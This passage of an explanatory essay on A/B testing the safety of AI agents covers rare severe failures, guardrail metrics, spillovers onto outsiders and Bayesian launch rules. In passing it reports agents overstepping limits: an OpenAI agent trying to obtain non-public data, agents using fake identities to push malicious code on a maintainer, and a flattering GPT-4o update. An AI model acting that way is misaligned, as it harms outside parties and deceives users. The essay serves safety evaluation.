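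OpenAI's review suggests how much work such judgments can take. It covers about 50 petabytes of records. AI systems running on roughly 7,000 processors filter possible cases before people examine them, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that OpenAI also sends notices when it can't establish whether information was meant to be public. OpenAI can see in its logs which page an agent opened, but only the website's owner may know whether that page was supposed to be open.

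People can also judge the same behaviour differently. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister called the agent's contacts with three other websites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But according to a timeline Information Age published in December, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three organizations, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

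Long jobs make it harder to find the cause of a failure. Huo and colleagues point out that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50. They describe several attempts to trace such failures automatically. The Who&When benchmark compares judging the whole run at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving the part where the mistake could be. Even leading models did badly at identifying the exact step. AgentRx, a system from 2026, writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, then checks every step against them. A third project, also from 2026, hides irrelevant parts of long programming logs and retrieves details when the investigation needs them. Huo and colleagues consider the newer systems promising but say even the best models have only modest accuracy.

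An A/B test can count a failure even if nobody knows which step caused it, but somebody has to recognize the failure first. When harms are rare, most of what an automatic judge flags will be harmless. Suppose the treatment arm again contains a million actions, and the judge catches 90% of severe failures but wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. It will flag about 1,000 harmless actions and, on average, 0.45 severe failures. At five minutes per flag, people could check them all in about 83 hours. If five minutes is enough to tell a contract from a draft, a company about to launch to 10 million users can afford that review.

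Without that human check, the number of flags is a poor guardrail metric. If the control arm also takes a million actions, each arm will have about 1,000 false flags, and chance differences of several dozen will hide a single real failure. The judge's error rate may also differ between the arms. If it wrongly flags unapproved deletions 20% more often because they look riskier, the treatment arm will have about 200 extra flags, a highly statistically significant difference unrelated to actual harm. The company could reduce this bias by hiding each action's arm from the judge, but that would require removing the approval clicks from the logs.

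## What does a test show when the harm falls on people outside it?

Even if a company recorded every loss its users suffered, its A/B tests could miss harm to other people. Suppose the file-editing assistant tidies a folder that its user shares with four colleagues, and deletes the contract one of them needs. The user has the tidy folder they wanted, but the colleague who lost the contract may be in the other arm of the test, or may not use the assistant at all.

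The calculations so far have mostly assumed that one user's version affects nobody else. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). As Microsoft describes it, each user's response doesn't depend on which version other users get. Interference occurs when one user's assignment changes another person's outcome. Economists use the broader term externality for a cost or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision behind it.

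### The total effect and the estimated difference

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, distinguish the effect of a full launch from the difference that a test measures. Let p be the share of users with the new version, and let μ_T(p) and μ_C(p) be the average outcomes of treated and control users at that share. Then

estimated difference = μ_T(p) − μ_C(p)

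total effect on users = μ_T(1) − μ_C(0)

The company wants to know the total effect on users, which is the average treatment effect. Without interference, neither average depends on p, so the two quantities are equal and the company can learn about a full launch from a test on 1% of its users.

Neither formula includes people who don't use the product. Suppose the new version of the assistant sends follow-up messages without asking. It sends ten more per user every two weeks, which saves the user 10 minutes of chasing replies, but each message costs its recipient 2 minutes. If b is the average gain to a user and e is the average cost to outsiders per user, then

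total effect on everyone = b − e = 10 − 20 = −10 minutes per user

estimated difference = b = +10 minutes per user

A larger sample can't correct this, because no metric includes e.

Harm to users can disappear from the comparison too, if it spreads evenly over both arms. Suppose everyone loses h(p) when a share p of users have the new version. Treated users then average b − h(p) and control users average −h(p), so

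estimated difference = b

total effect on users = b − h(1)

The control arm should show what happens without the change, but here the control users are already suffering from it.

### When agents slow a shared service

Suppose the assistant's users all share one file-search service that can answer 100 requests a minute. When everyone has the version that asks for approval, 60 requests arrive each minute. The autonomous version looks through more folders and sends 50% more requests per user. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random answering times, the average response time in minutes is 1/(100 − arrivals per minute).

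| Users with the new version | Requests per minute | Response time, treatment arm | Response time, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | 1.5 seconds |
| 1% | 60.3 | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 50% | 75 | 2.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| All | 90 | 6.0 seconds | – |

Requests from both arms wait in the same queue, so a guardrail metric for response time shows no difference between the arms, whatever share of users is in the treatment. Yet a full launch makes responses take four times as long. The company might notice that even control users wait longer than they did before the test, but treating half the users adds only a fifth of the delay that a full launch would (0.9 of 4.5 seconds).

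A different guardrail, requests per user, would reveal the problem, because treated users send 50% more requests and that difference doesn't cancel. If the company also knows how many requests the service can handle, it can predict the slowdown before the launch. It may not know the limit for a service that somebody else owns.

Spang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a laboratory, where ten applications shared one network link and each used either one or two connections. When some used one and others used two, those with two sent data twice as fast, and both groups had to resend the same share of their data, so switching to two connections would have looked like an improvement in an A/B test. When all ten used two, none was faster than when all ten used one, and the share of data they had to resend had tripled.

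Interference can also hide benefits. During the pandemic, Netflix capped the quality of its video streams to relieve crowded networks. To measure the effect, Spang and colleagues used two similar links to the same internet provider, capping 95% of viewing sessions on one and 5% on the other. On each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower data speeds than uncapped ones, so the cap seemed to reduce speeds. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link were 12% faster than uncapped sessions on the other link, because the cap had relieved congestion for every session on the link, including the uncapped ones. Netflix has thousands of such links, but only these two were suitable for the comparison.

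### When the user gains from the harm

User satisfaction can be a misleading metric for an agent that deals with people other than its user. If an assistant sends more follow-up messages, its user may get more replies and give it a higher rating, while the recipients lose more time. A company that tests ten versions and launches the one users rate highest may choose the one that pesters recipients most.

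Bug reports create the same conflict. An agent that files twenty urgent reports with an open-source project (one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) may get its user's bug fixed sooner, but the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to read all twenty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. For example, an agent used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The report shows that agents can target people who never chose to deal with them, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards.

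When agents compete for something scarce, harm to control users can even increase the benefit a test measures. Suppose 2,000 users want 1,000 appointments, so each has a 50% chance of getting one. In the test, half of the users have an assistant that books a slot the moment it opens. These treated users get 700 appointments and the control users get 300. The estimated effect is 40 percentage points, half of which is the control users' loss. After the launch, everyone has an equally fast assistant, so each user has a 50% chance again and the total effect is zero. If the assistants also book spare slots and cancel them too late for anyone else to use, the total effect is negative.

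A change to a shared file can affect people in both arms of a test and people outside it. *Designing A/B tests in a collaboration network* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2018) explains that Google Cloud's customers form networks around shared projects. Tests on these customers therefore violate the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which requires that one customer's treatment not affect another's outcome.

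Suppose each $500,000 loss in the worked example falls equally on the assistant's user and four colleagues who share the folder. Colleagues in the test are equally likely to be in either arm, so their losses cancel on average, and the test doesn't measure losses to colleagues outside it. Only the user's $100,000 affects the average comparison, so the average estimate is $2 − $1 = +$1 per user, although the true effect is −$3.

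### Testing whole organizations

To include the colleagues' losses, the company can assign everyone in an organization to the same arm. If all five people who share a folder have the same version, the full $500,000 counts against the version that caused it. This design, called cluster randomization, assigns groups instead of individuals. Many companies already use it for business software because their customers want all employees to have the same features.

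Randomizing by organization instead of by user leaves far fewer independent units. In an example from Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work*, 500,000 users in organizations of about 100 people make only 5,000 units. In Microsoft's tests, the smallest detectable effect was at least ten times as large as when randomizing by user. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (Ba, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn has at least a hundred times fewer customer contracts than individual users, which can make the variance a hundred times larger. This is consistent with Microsoft's figure, because the smallest detectable effect grows with the square root of the variance, so a hundredfold increase in variance makes it ten times as large.

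A tenfold loss of sensitivity would make the assistant's everyday gain hard to detect. With 50,000 users in each arm, a test that assigned individuals could detect a gain of about 90 cents with 80% power. After the loss, the gain would have to be about $9 to be detected with the same power. Even if no severe failure occurred, the $2 everyday gain would be statistically significant in only about 9% of tests. A rule that requires a significant gain would then block most launches, including good ones.

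Microsoft improved sensitivity most by combining CUPED with the removal of extreme values, but that would also remove the assistant's severe losses.

A test that counts severe failures loses less power. If the failures happen in different organizations, the exact test still needs about 790,000 users per arm, or 7,900 organizations of 100 people.

Users who leave can also bias this comparison. A bad feature can drive away many users without any organization ending its contract, so Ba and colleagues compare the number of active users in the two arms as well as the number of contracts.

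### Testing groups of competitors, regions or days

Assigning whole organizations doesn't help when the harmed person works somewhere else. A company can instead group people who compete with one another. For the appointments, it could give the new version to everyone in some cities and to nobody in others.

Airbnb compared higher and lower guest fees in an experiment reported by Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. It grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search. In a quarter of the groups it randomized the fee for each listing separately, and in the rest it gave every listing in a group the same fee. Randomizing individual listings overstated the bookings lost to higher fees, because guests who avoided the more expensive listings could book cheaper ones nearby. Holtz and colleagues attribute about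 33% of that estimated loss to this interference between listings.

In another Airbnb test, of price suggestions for hosts, interference may have accounted for 54% of the estimated effect. But the difference between the two designs wasn't statistically significant. Holtz and colleagues calculate that the test could have detected only extremely severe bias, even though the marketplace had more than five million listings.

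A switchback test switches the whole system between versions at random intervals. For the file-search service, the company could give everyone the new version on some days and the old version on the others. It would then measure 6 seconds against 1.5 seconds, which is the true effect. But users on the same day affect one another, so Spang and colleagues treat each interval as roughly one data point. A two-week test that switches daily has 14 data points, however many users it includes. Shorter intervals give more data points, but a queue left over from one version can then slow the next.

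A company can get more from such data if it knows how the queue works. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) models customers who decide whether to join a queue after seeing its length and the price. It uses the model to calculate how each person's decision changes the wait for everyone after them. If the queue follows the model, one of the paper's methods is never less accurate than the usual switchback analysis. That method can also estimate the effect of a small price change on the whole system when the company randomizes individual customers.

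Engineers can sometimes divide the shared resource too. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #95*, a guide for programmers at Google, recommends designing tests so that shared machines or data centres are part of the experiment. The company could run two copies of the file-search service, one for each arm, each with half the original capacity. Response times would be 12 and 3 seconds, longer than in normal use but in the correct ratio of four to one.

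Switching everyone to the new version can be dangerous when its failures are irreversible. Spang and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and accuracy, because a fully accurate measurement requires exposing all traffic to a version nobody has tested at scale. If the assistant's company switched all 10 million users, the new version would cause an average of seven severe failures each day it ran.

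### Asking the people on the other end

Surveys can measure common annoyances among people who receive an assistant's messages. The company can count each recipient in the arm of the user whose assistant wrote to them, then ask a random sample whether the message wasted their time. Suppose 10% say yes in the control arm and 11% in the treatment. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 14,700 answers per arm. If one recipient in 20 replies, the company must ask about 295,000 people per arm. It would have to ask more people if several recipients heard from the same assistant, because their answers would tend to be alike.

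A complaint channel is better for serious harm because people can use it whenever they discover the damage. It works only if they can tell that an assistant was responsible and know where to complain. A link in every message the assistant sends could give them this information, but a person whose shared file has disappeared receives no message. Only a fraction of the people harmed complain to the company, which increases the required sample just as unrecorded harm to users does.

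### Protecting a group from spillovers

If a company knows who might be harmed and records their outcomes, it can include those outcomes in the launch rule. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) does this for a ride-hailing platform that pays drivers extra to work in selected zones. The payments can draw drivers away from neighbouring zones where passengers already wait longest. The platform wants more trips overall, but its guardrail limits how many trips those underserved zones can lose.

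Their method, ESGUARD, uses data from half-hour periods in which each zone gets the payment or not at random. It assumes that trips in a zone depend on whether the zone itself gets the payment and on what share of its neighbours do. The data rarely contain every combination that a proposed plan would create, so ESGUARD also uses periods with similar combinations. That can bias the estimate, so the method calculates a worst case:

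lower limit = estimated effect − largest plausible bias − allowance for chance

The allowance for chance covers all the plans together, because the best-looking of many plans may rank first by luck. A plan passes if its lower limit is no worse than the loss the platform will accept. ESGUARD chooses the passing plan with the largest estimated gain, or keeps the current system if no plan passes with a positive gain.

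Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulator based on 3.1 million real ride-hailing trips in New York. They invented the effects of the payments, so they knew which plans were unsafe. In the scenario where only underserved zones lost trips to their neighbours, they gave ESGUARD six months of simulated data. Of the plans it chose, 0.06% violated the guardrail, compared with 16% for a rule that used only the estimated effects.

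Because of this protection, ESGUARD kept the current system in about a quarter of the simulations, and its average gain was 43% smaller than that of the simpler rule. With only one month of data, it kept the current system 76% of the time.

The method also depends on knowing how harm spreads. When the simulated effects followed trip routes to distant zones instead of passing between neighbouring ones, more than half of the plans it chose violated the guardrail. With the correct map of those effects, it almost never chose a plan that violated the guardrail, but only because it kept the current system in 98% of simulations.

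The platform at least knows where its underserved zones are and counts the trips in each, but the assistant's company has no list of the strangers its product may write to and no record of their losses.

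## Is a harm metric without a significant change evidence of safety?

Under the usual launch rule, a guardrail metric passes if it shows no statistically significant loss. With too little data, the metric will usually pass whether or not the change is harmful, so a pass alone does not show that the change did no harm.

Medical researchers can also mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. One example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although their reported calculation suggested they needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by the amount they considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. They concluded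 that the treatments were equally effective, yet their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Dmitriev and colleagues describe the same mistake in online tests. In one test on MSN.com, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which wasn't significant. A change of that size would matter to the business, but the confidence interval covered about ±5%, and the test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more. The test therefore couldn't show that page views had stayed the same. According to InfoQ (2025), Spotify classes a neutral test with too little data on any key metric as "no learning", along with tests that broke or stopped early.

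The assistant's company could make this mistake with its count of severe failures. Five destroyed archives in the treatment group and none in the control group is not a significant difference by the exact test, so the guardrail would pass if the company checked only for significant harm.

### Why scarce data make the rule easier to pass

Some changes aren't meant to improve any metric. A team may want to move a product to a new code library, for instance, and only needs to know that nothing gets worse. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, call these neutral launches. They report that most testing platforms approve them if the 95% confidence interval for the effect contains zero, which means

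|estimate| ≤ 1.96 × standard error

A change passes if the test finds no significant loss. The larger the standard error, the larger the loss a change can cause and still pass. Suppose one change reduces the assistant's everyday value by $1 per user and another by 10 cents, with no severe failures in either case. The table gives each change's chance of passing.

| Users per arm | Standard error | Chance that a $1 loss passes | Chance that a 10-cent loss passes |
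|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $3.16 | 95% | 97% |
| 5,000 | $1.00 | 83% | 97% |
| 50,000 | $0.32 | 11% | 95% |
| 5 million | $0.03 | 0% | 11% |

A team that wants its change approved therefore has a reason to run a small test. A very large test, by contrast, will usually block a change that causes a 10-cent loss, even though the company might accept that loss in return for a more reliable system.

Airbnb adds a condition to keep tests from passing more easily because they are small. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), one of the company's guardrails requires the standard error to be less than a set fraction, such as 0.8, of the loss at which the company escalates a change. If the assistant's company escalated at a loss of $1, it would need about 7,800 users per arm to get the standard error below 80 cents. Airbnb's guardrails flag about 25 experiments a month, and the company stops about five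 of those after review.

### Asking for evidence of no harm

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses a margin Δ, the largest loss it is willing to accept. If δ is the true effect, with losses negative, the two hypotheses are

- null hypothesis: δ ≤ −Δ (the loss is at least as large as the margin)
- alternative: δ > −Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The metric passes only if the test rejects the null hypothesis, which requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above −Δ. A small test has a wide interval and will usually fail. That failure isn't evidence of harm, and it may be sensible to collect more data. The automated system in *AgentX* can return "extend" as well as "keep" or "discard".

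Choosing the margin is often the hard part of a non-inferiority test. Schultzberg thinks it is also useful, because the team must decide how much of one metric it would give up for another. A generous margin can defeat that purpose, though. A change can pass the test and still be significantly worse if the loss is smaller than the margin. This is one reason Spotify also checks every guardrail metric for a significant loss.

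For a rare harm with the same rate p in both arms, the standard error of the difference is about √(2p/n). A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, needs 1.645 standard errors for significance at the 5% level. Another 0.84 gives 80% power. The margin must therefore equal about 2.49 standard errors, so

n ≈ 12.4p/Δ²

If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000 and the non-inferiority margin is half that rate, each arm needs about 5 million users, about 50 of whom will be harmed. That is fewer than the 7.85 million per arm needed to detect a real 50% rise, because the non-inferiority test is one-sided and its calculation assumes no rise, which means fewer failures and less variance. But a company may not want to accept a 50% rise in a severe harm, and a margin of a tenth of the baseline rate requires about 124 million users per arm.

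The formula doesn't work for the worked example, where the control arm has no severe failures. The company could instead set the margin at the break-even rate of one failure per 250,000 users. By the rule of three, it would then need 750,000 treated users without a failure. In a test with 50,000, no version can pass the guardrail even if nobody loses a file, so the company would reject a perfectly safe version as well as the harmful one.

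Even a test with 750,000 users is too small to pass good versions reliably. A version that fails for one user in a million has an expected loss of 50 cents per user, well below the $2 gain, but it would get through the test without a failure only 47% of the time.

### What Spotify corrects when it adds guardrails

Each extra guardrail gives a company another chance to reject a change. Schultzberg and colleagues work out how this affects the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a change.

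A harmful change can launch only if it passes every non-inferiority test. If its harm equals the margin on one metric, it has a 5% chance of passing that test, and adding other tests can't raise its chance of launching above 5%. Spotify therefore uses the full 5% level for each guardrail, but divides the 5% among its success metrics because a significant gain on any one of them is enough.

Good changes have a harder time. If G independent guardrails each have 80% power to show that a harmless change is harmless, the chance that all of them pass is 0.8ᴳ. This is 33% for five guardrails and 11% for ten. To compensate, Spotify plans each test with a power of about

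1 − β/(G + 1)

where β is the chance of rejecting a good change that the company accepts for the whole decision. With β at 20% and ten guardrails, each test needs about 98% power. For the harm that affects 1 user in 100,000, with a margin of half that rate, the requirement rises from 5 million to about 11 million users per arm.

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrail metrics, all independent of one another. Under the decision rule, good changes shipped 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them.

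The correction for extra guardrails protects good changes but requires larger samples. Schultzberg and colleagues say that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it needs too many users. A count of severe failures needs more users than almost any other metric, so it is an obvious candidate to leave out.

### Multiplying the chance of harm by its size

Alcain and colleagues propose a different rule for neutral launches, based on what they call expected Bayesian loss. Expected loss in A/B testing is an older idea, which *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors* (2025) credits to a 2015 white paper by Stucchio.

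Bayesian methods start from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible effect is before the test, and use the data to update it to a posterior. If θ is the true effect, the loss from launching is −θ when θ is negative and zero otherwise. Averaged over the posterior, this gives

expected loss = (chance that θ is negative) × (average size of the loss if it is)

The company launches the change if the expected loss is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the loss is above an upper threshold, and reviews it if the loss is between the two.

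Alcain and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible beforehand, and assume that the estimate follows a bell curve. The expected loss then depends only on the estimate m and its standard error s:

expected loss = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. A company can calculate this from results its testing platform already reports.

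If the estimate is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 standard errors. For the assistant's everyday value, that is $1.26 with 500 users per arm and 13 cents with 50,000. A small test is now harder to pass than a large one with the same estimate. If two changes each have a 30% chance of doing harm, the one with the larger standard error has the larger expected loss, because its harm could be greater.

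The evidence for the method is limited so far. Alcain and colleagues checked it on 17 past experiments. An expert committee had launched 14 of them and blocked three. With the blocking threshold at an expected loss of 1% of the metric, the method matched all 17 decisions, but they had chosen that threshold using the same experiments. When they set the threshold for each experiment using only the others, the method matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks.

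A simpler rule, which blocked changes with more than an 80% chance of harm, did equally well. Alcain and colleagues explain that the standard errors in these experiments were too similar for the two rules to give different results. They had no objective record of which changes had done harm, so the check measures agreement with the committee. They also warn that a wrong assumption about the shape of the posterior, such as ignoring heavy tails, affects expected loss more than it affects the chance of harm.

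### The rules applied to the assistant

Suppose the assistant's company uses finished jobs as its success metric and dollar value per user as its guardrail. The number of finished jobs rises significantly, so the launch depends on the guardrail. The table shows the three most common results.

| Severe losses in the treatment arm | Share of tests | 95% interval for the effect per user | Significant loss? | Expected loss per user |
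|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | +$1.38 to +$2.62 | No | Almost $0 |
| 1 | 30% | −$27.60 to +$11.60 | No | $9.20 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −$45.70 to +$9.70 | No | $18.70 |

If the company only requires that the guardrail metric show no statistically significant loss, it launches the harmful version in all three cases. It would take about five severe losses to block the launch, and that many almost never occur.

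Expected loss does much better once a single archive has disappeared. The estimate is then −$8 with a standard error of $10, which gives a 79% chance of harm and an average harm of $11.67 if there is any. Multiplied together, they come to $9.20 per user. A company that blocks launches above, say, $1 will stop this one. The figure is about three times the true harm of $3, but nobody needs a precise estimate to see that the lost archive deserves investigation. (The company must calculate the expected loss before capping, which would hide the lost archive.)

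When the data contain no severe loss, the estimate is +$2 with a standard error of 32 cents. The formula then gives an expected loss of less than a billionth of a cent, so the company launches. With a $1 threshold, the company therefore launches the harmful version in 61% of tests. The launch rule that required a significant gain in dollar value had the same failure rate.

### Why the expected loss can be almost zero

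The bell-curve approximation causes most of the error. It estimates the spread of outcomes from the sample, and a sample without a disaster contains only everyday outcomes. A true effect of −$3 then appears almost impossible, because it would be about 16 standard errors below the estimate. Yet 61% of tests with a true effect of −$3 produce a sample without a disaster.

The flat prior contains no information about disasters that could correct the mistake, but a more pessimistic prior for the average effect would hardly help. Suppose the company starts with a bell-curve prior centred on the correct answer, −$3, with a standard deviation of $3. After a test without a severe loss, the data look so precise that they outweigh the prior. The posterior is centred on +$1.95, and the expected loss is still practically zero.

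The company needs a model that separates everyday outcomes from rare losses and includes a prior for how often the rare losses occur. In the simplest version, the assistant either causes a severe failure for one user in 100,000 or never causes one. A test with 50,000 treated users has a 61% chance of containing no severe failures if the assistant is dangerous, and a 100% chance if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, a test without severe failures therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is dangerous by 0.61.

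| Chance that it is dangerous, before the test | The same chance, after no failures | Expected loss per user | Expected net effect per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | $0.02 | +$1.97 |
| 10% | 6.3% | $0.19 | +$1.68 |
| 50% | 38% | $1.13 | +$0.11 |
| 60% | 48% | $1.43 | −$0.38 |

The test hardly changes the company's view of the danger, so the decision depends mainly on what the company believed beforehand. It also depends on whether the company counts gains, which Meta's expected loss deliberately leaves out. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, compare the expected losses from launching and from rolling back, including the benefits that a rollback gives up. If launching and rolling back cost the same, a company using their rule would approve the assistant in the first three rows. A company that blocks any launch with an expected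 loss above 10 cents would approve it only in the first.

Choosing a source for the prior is harder. Ng and Imbens build theirs from past experiments in Amazon's supply chain, and Alcain and colleagues suggest using a platform's earlier neutral launches. Using past data works well for ordinary effects, and it raised the rate of significant results by 38% in more than 70 Amazon experiments. But such a prior depends on past changes being similar to the new one, and the assistant's company has no past tests of unapproved deletions.

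Alcain and colleagues note that an informative prior reduces false alarms but also requires stronger evidence before the company blocks a harmful change. They plan to explore a prior that leaves extreme results almost unchanged, so that a catastrophic loss would still trigger a block. Such a prior would help only if the loss occurred during the test.

### The case for the simple rule

A test with 50,000 treated users can't prove that even a new font won't cause rare disasters, so a company that demanded such proof for every possible harm would block almost every launch, including many good ones.

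Rejecting good changes also does harm, which in medicine can include deaths. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for people who had had a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, although the combined data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Because most of the trials lacked significance, doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of the main drug, streptokinase. Those trials were looking for a benefit rather than trying to rule out a harm, but in both cases, demanding statistical proof from small samples can keep people from something that would help them.

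Non-inferiority tests are also harder to run. Schultzberg argues that teams new to testing should start by just checking guardrails for significant losses, because this is better than having no guardrails, and having to choose margins they don't understand would slow their progress. Even at Spotify, some metrics in each experiment only have to avoid a significant loss. Schultzberg and colleagues defend this as a compromise that needs no margin and still catches major problems.

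A harm metric without a significant change is good evidence of safety when the harm is common. If a new checkout page makes purchases fail for 5% of users, a test of ordinary size will reveal it, so the absence of a significant loss is evidence against a problem that large. The same result in the same test is almost no evidence against a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

### When to require the stricter test

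Altman and Bland suggest that the importance of seeking stronger evidence depends on how serious the suspected effect is and how many people it could reach. Both are high for the assistant, which could cause losses of $500,000 and has 10 million users. For a software company, it also matters whether it can undo the harm and whether the change creates a plausible new way to cause it. A company can fix a slow checkout page by rolling back the change, but rolling back the assistant wouldn't restore an archive it had overwritten. Permission to delete files unasked clearly creates a new way to cause harm, unlike a new font.

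A change that meets all of these conditions justifies a non-inferiority test on the severe failure itself, with a margin based on the losses the company could accept. For most other changes, the company can reserve non-inferiority tests for a few important metrics and check the rest for significant losses.

The assistant's company has 10 million users, so it could try to collect the 750,000 treated users it needs. If the new version fails for one user in 100,000, completing the test would cause an average of 7.5 severe failures and $3.75 million in losses. The test can't pass as planned after even one failure, so the company should stop at the first lost archive, which would come after about 100,000 treated users on average.

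The company could also narrow the launch. If the new version moved files to a recoverable folder without asking but still needed approval to overwrite or permanently delete them, the company could apply the simple rule to the moves and wouldn't have to prove that overwriting and deletion were safe.

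## How does undetected harm add up over many launches?

A company using the launch rules described so far judges one change at a time. It can apply its rule correctly to every test and still end up with a much more dangerous product than it started with, because no single test measures the total harm from all the launches.

### Twenty small additions

Suppose the assistant's company tests twenty changes over a year, such as letting the assistant overwrite files without asking, send messages, or pay invoices. Each change adds $2 of everyday value per user every two weeks, but also causes severe failures for one more user in 100,000. The success metric is the number of finished jobs, which rises with every change. The guardrail metric is the number of severe failures.

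With 50,000 treated users, each test produces, on average, half an extra failure. Each change has at least a 97% chance of passing the guardrail. If all twenty launch, severe failures affect one in 5,000 users every two weeks. Together, the changes give each user $40 in everyday value but cause an average of $100 in losses.

The tests also get weaker as the harm accumulates, because the company compares each new change with the current product, which includes the earlier launches. In the first test, it has to distinguish one failure per 100,000 users from none, which takes about 790,000 users per arm. By the twentieth, it has to distinguish 20 failures per 100,000 from 19, which takes about 31 million users per arm, and the company has only 10 million users.

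A company that recorded every failure would notice the problem without a test, because the first launch alone would destroy about 100 archives every two weeks. Accumulation is dangerous mainly when losses go unrecorded, are discovered late or look like ordinary accidents.

### Changes that are worse together

Adding up the harm each launch causes on its own can understate the total, because one launch can make another more harmful. Suppose a severe failure happens when the assistant mistakenly deletes an irreplaceable file and nobody stops it. One launch widens the assistant's permissions, so more of its mistaken deletions hit such files. Another lets it run longer unattended, so people stop fewer of those deletions.

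| Version | Users with an unstopped mistake | Share of mistakes that hit an irreplaceable file | Severe failures per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Wider permissions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Longer runs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Both | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

Each change alone adds nine failures per million users, so addition predicts 19 with both. The true number is 100.

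Whether the tests can show this depends on how many users get both changes. If the company tests them at the same time, each on 50,000 of its 10 million users, only about 250 people will have both, with an expected 0.025 severe failures among them. If it launches the wider permissions first, everyone in the treatment arm of the second test will have both changes, so that test will at least measure the effect of adding the second change to the first.

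Large companies run many tests at once. Bing (2013) reported that almost every user was in about 15 experiments, which made 30 billion possible combinations. According to Azevedo and colleagues, technology companies once debated whether to test changes in combination or to run parallel tests and analyse each by itself. The industry moved towards parallel tests, which they take as support for assuming that gains add up. That seems reasonable for small changes to a results page. It is weaker evidence about permissions, and twenty changes form 190 pairs. (OpenAI suspected a combined effect in 2025, when a GPT-4o update made of individually promising changes turned out excessively flattering.)

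### Why launched changes look better than they are

A test's estimate is the true effect plus a chance error. Changes whose errors make them look better are more likely to pass, so the average error among launched changes is above zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose the true everyday effects of the company's ideas average zero and have a standard deviation of 32 cents, the same as the standard error of its tests. About 8% of ideas will show a significant gain. Their estimates average 82 cents, but their true effects average only 41 cents. If both the true effects and the errors follow bell curves, the correction is

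expected true effect = μ + v²/(v² + s²) × (m − μ)

where m is the estimate, s is its standard error, and μ and v are the average and standard deviation of the true effects of all ideas. The noisier the test, the more the formula pulls its estimate towards the average idea.

This matters when the company weighs a gain against a harm it knows about. One severe failure per million users costs an average of 50 cents per user. A measured gain of 82 cents seems to cover that cost, but the expected true gain is 41 cents, which is 9 cents too little.

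In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) show that the bias shrinks with more users per test but doesn't average out over more tests. Twenty such launches would appear to add $16.50 per user but would actually add about half that. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, warns that such sums can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved and distort how a company divides its resources.

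Repeating the winning tests would give fresh estimates, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls this prohibitively expensive on a large scale. Chou and colleagues instead split each test's users, choose the winner from one part and estimate its effect from the rest. They used this method to compare launch rules on 123 past Netflix tests, and estimated that a new rule, which Netflix adopted, would have raised the total gain by 33%.

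Selection can also make the safety record look clean. Suppose the company blocks any change whose test contains a severe failure. To launch twenty changes that each harm one user in 100,000, it has to test about 33. The twenty successful tests then cover a million treated users with no severe failures. The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests, because the company selected them for having no failures. It would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 per million, when the true rate is 10 per million. All of the failures, about 16 on average, are in the tests of the 13 blocked changes. The company has to count those tests too to learn how dangerous its changes usually are.

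### Trying again until a test passes

A team whose launch is blocked can adjust its change and test it again. If the adjustment doesn't reduce the danger, the second test only gives the change another chance to pass by luck. A version that harms one user in 100,000 has a 61% chance of getting through one test without a severe failure, an 85% chance of doing so at least once in two tests, and a 94% chance in three.

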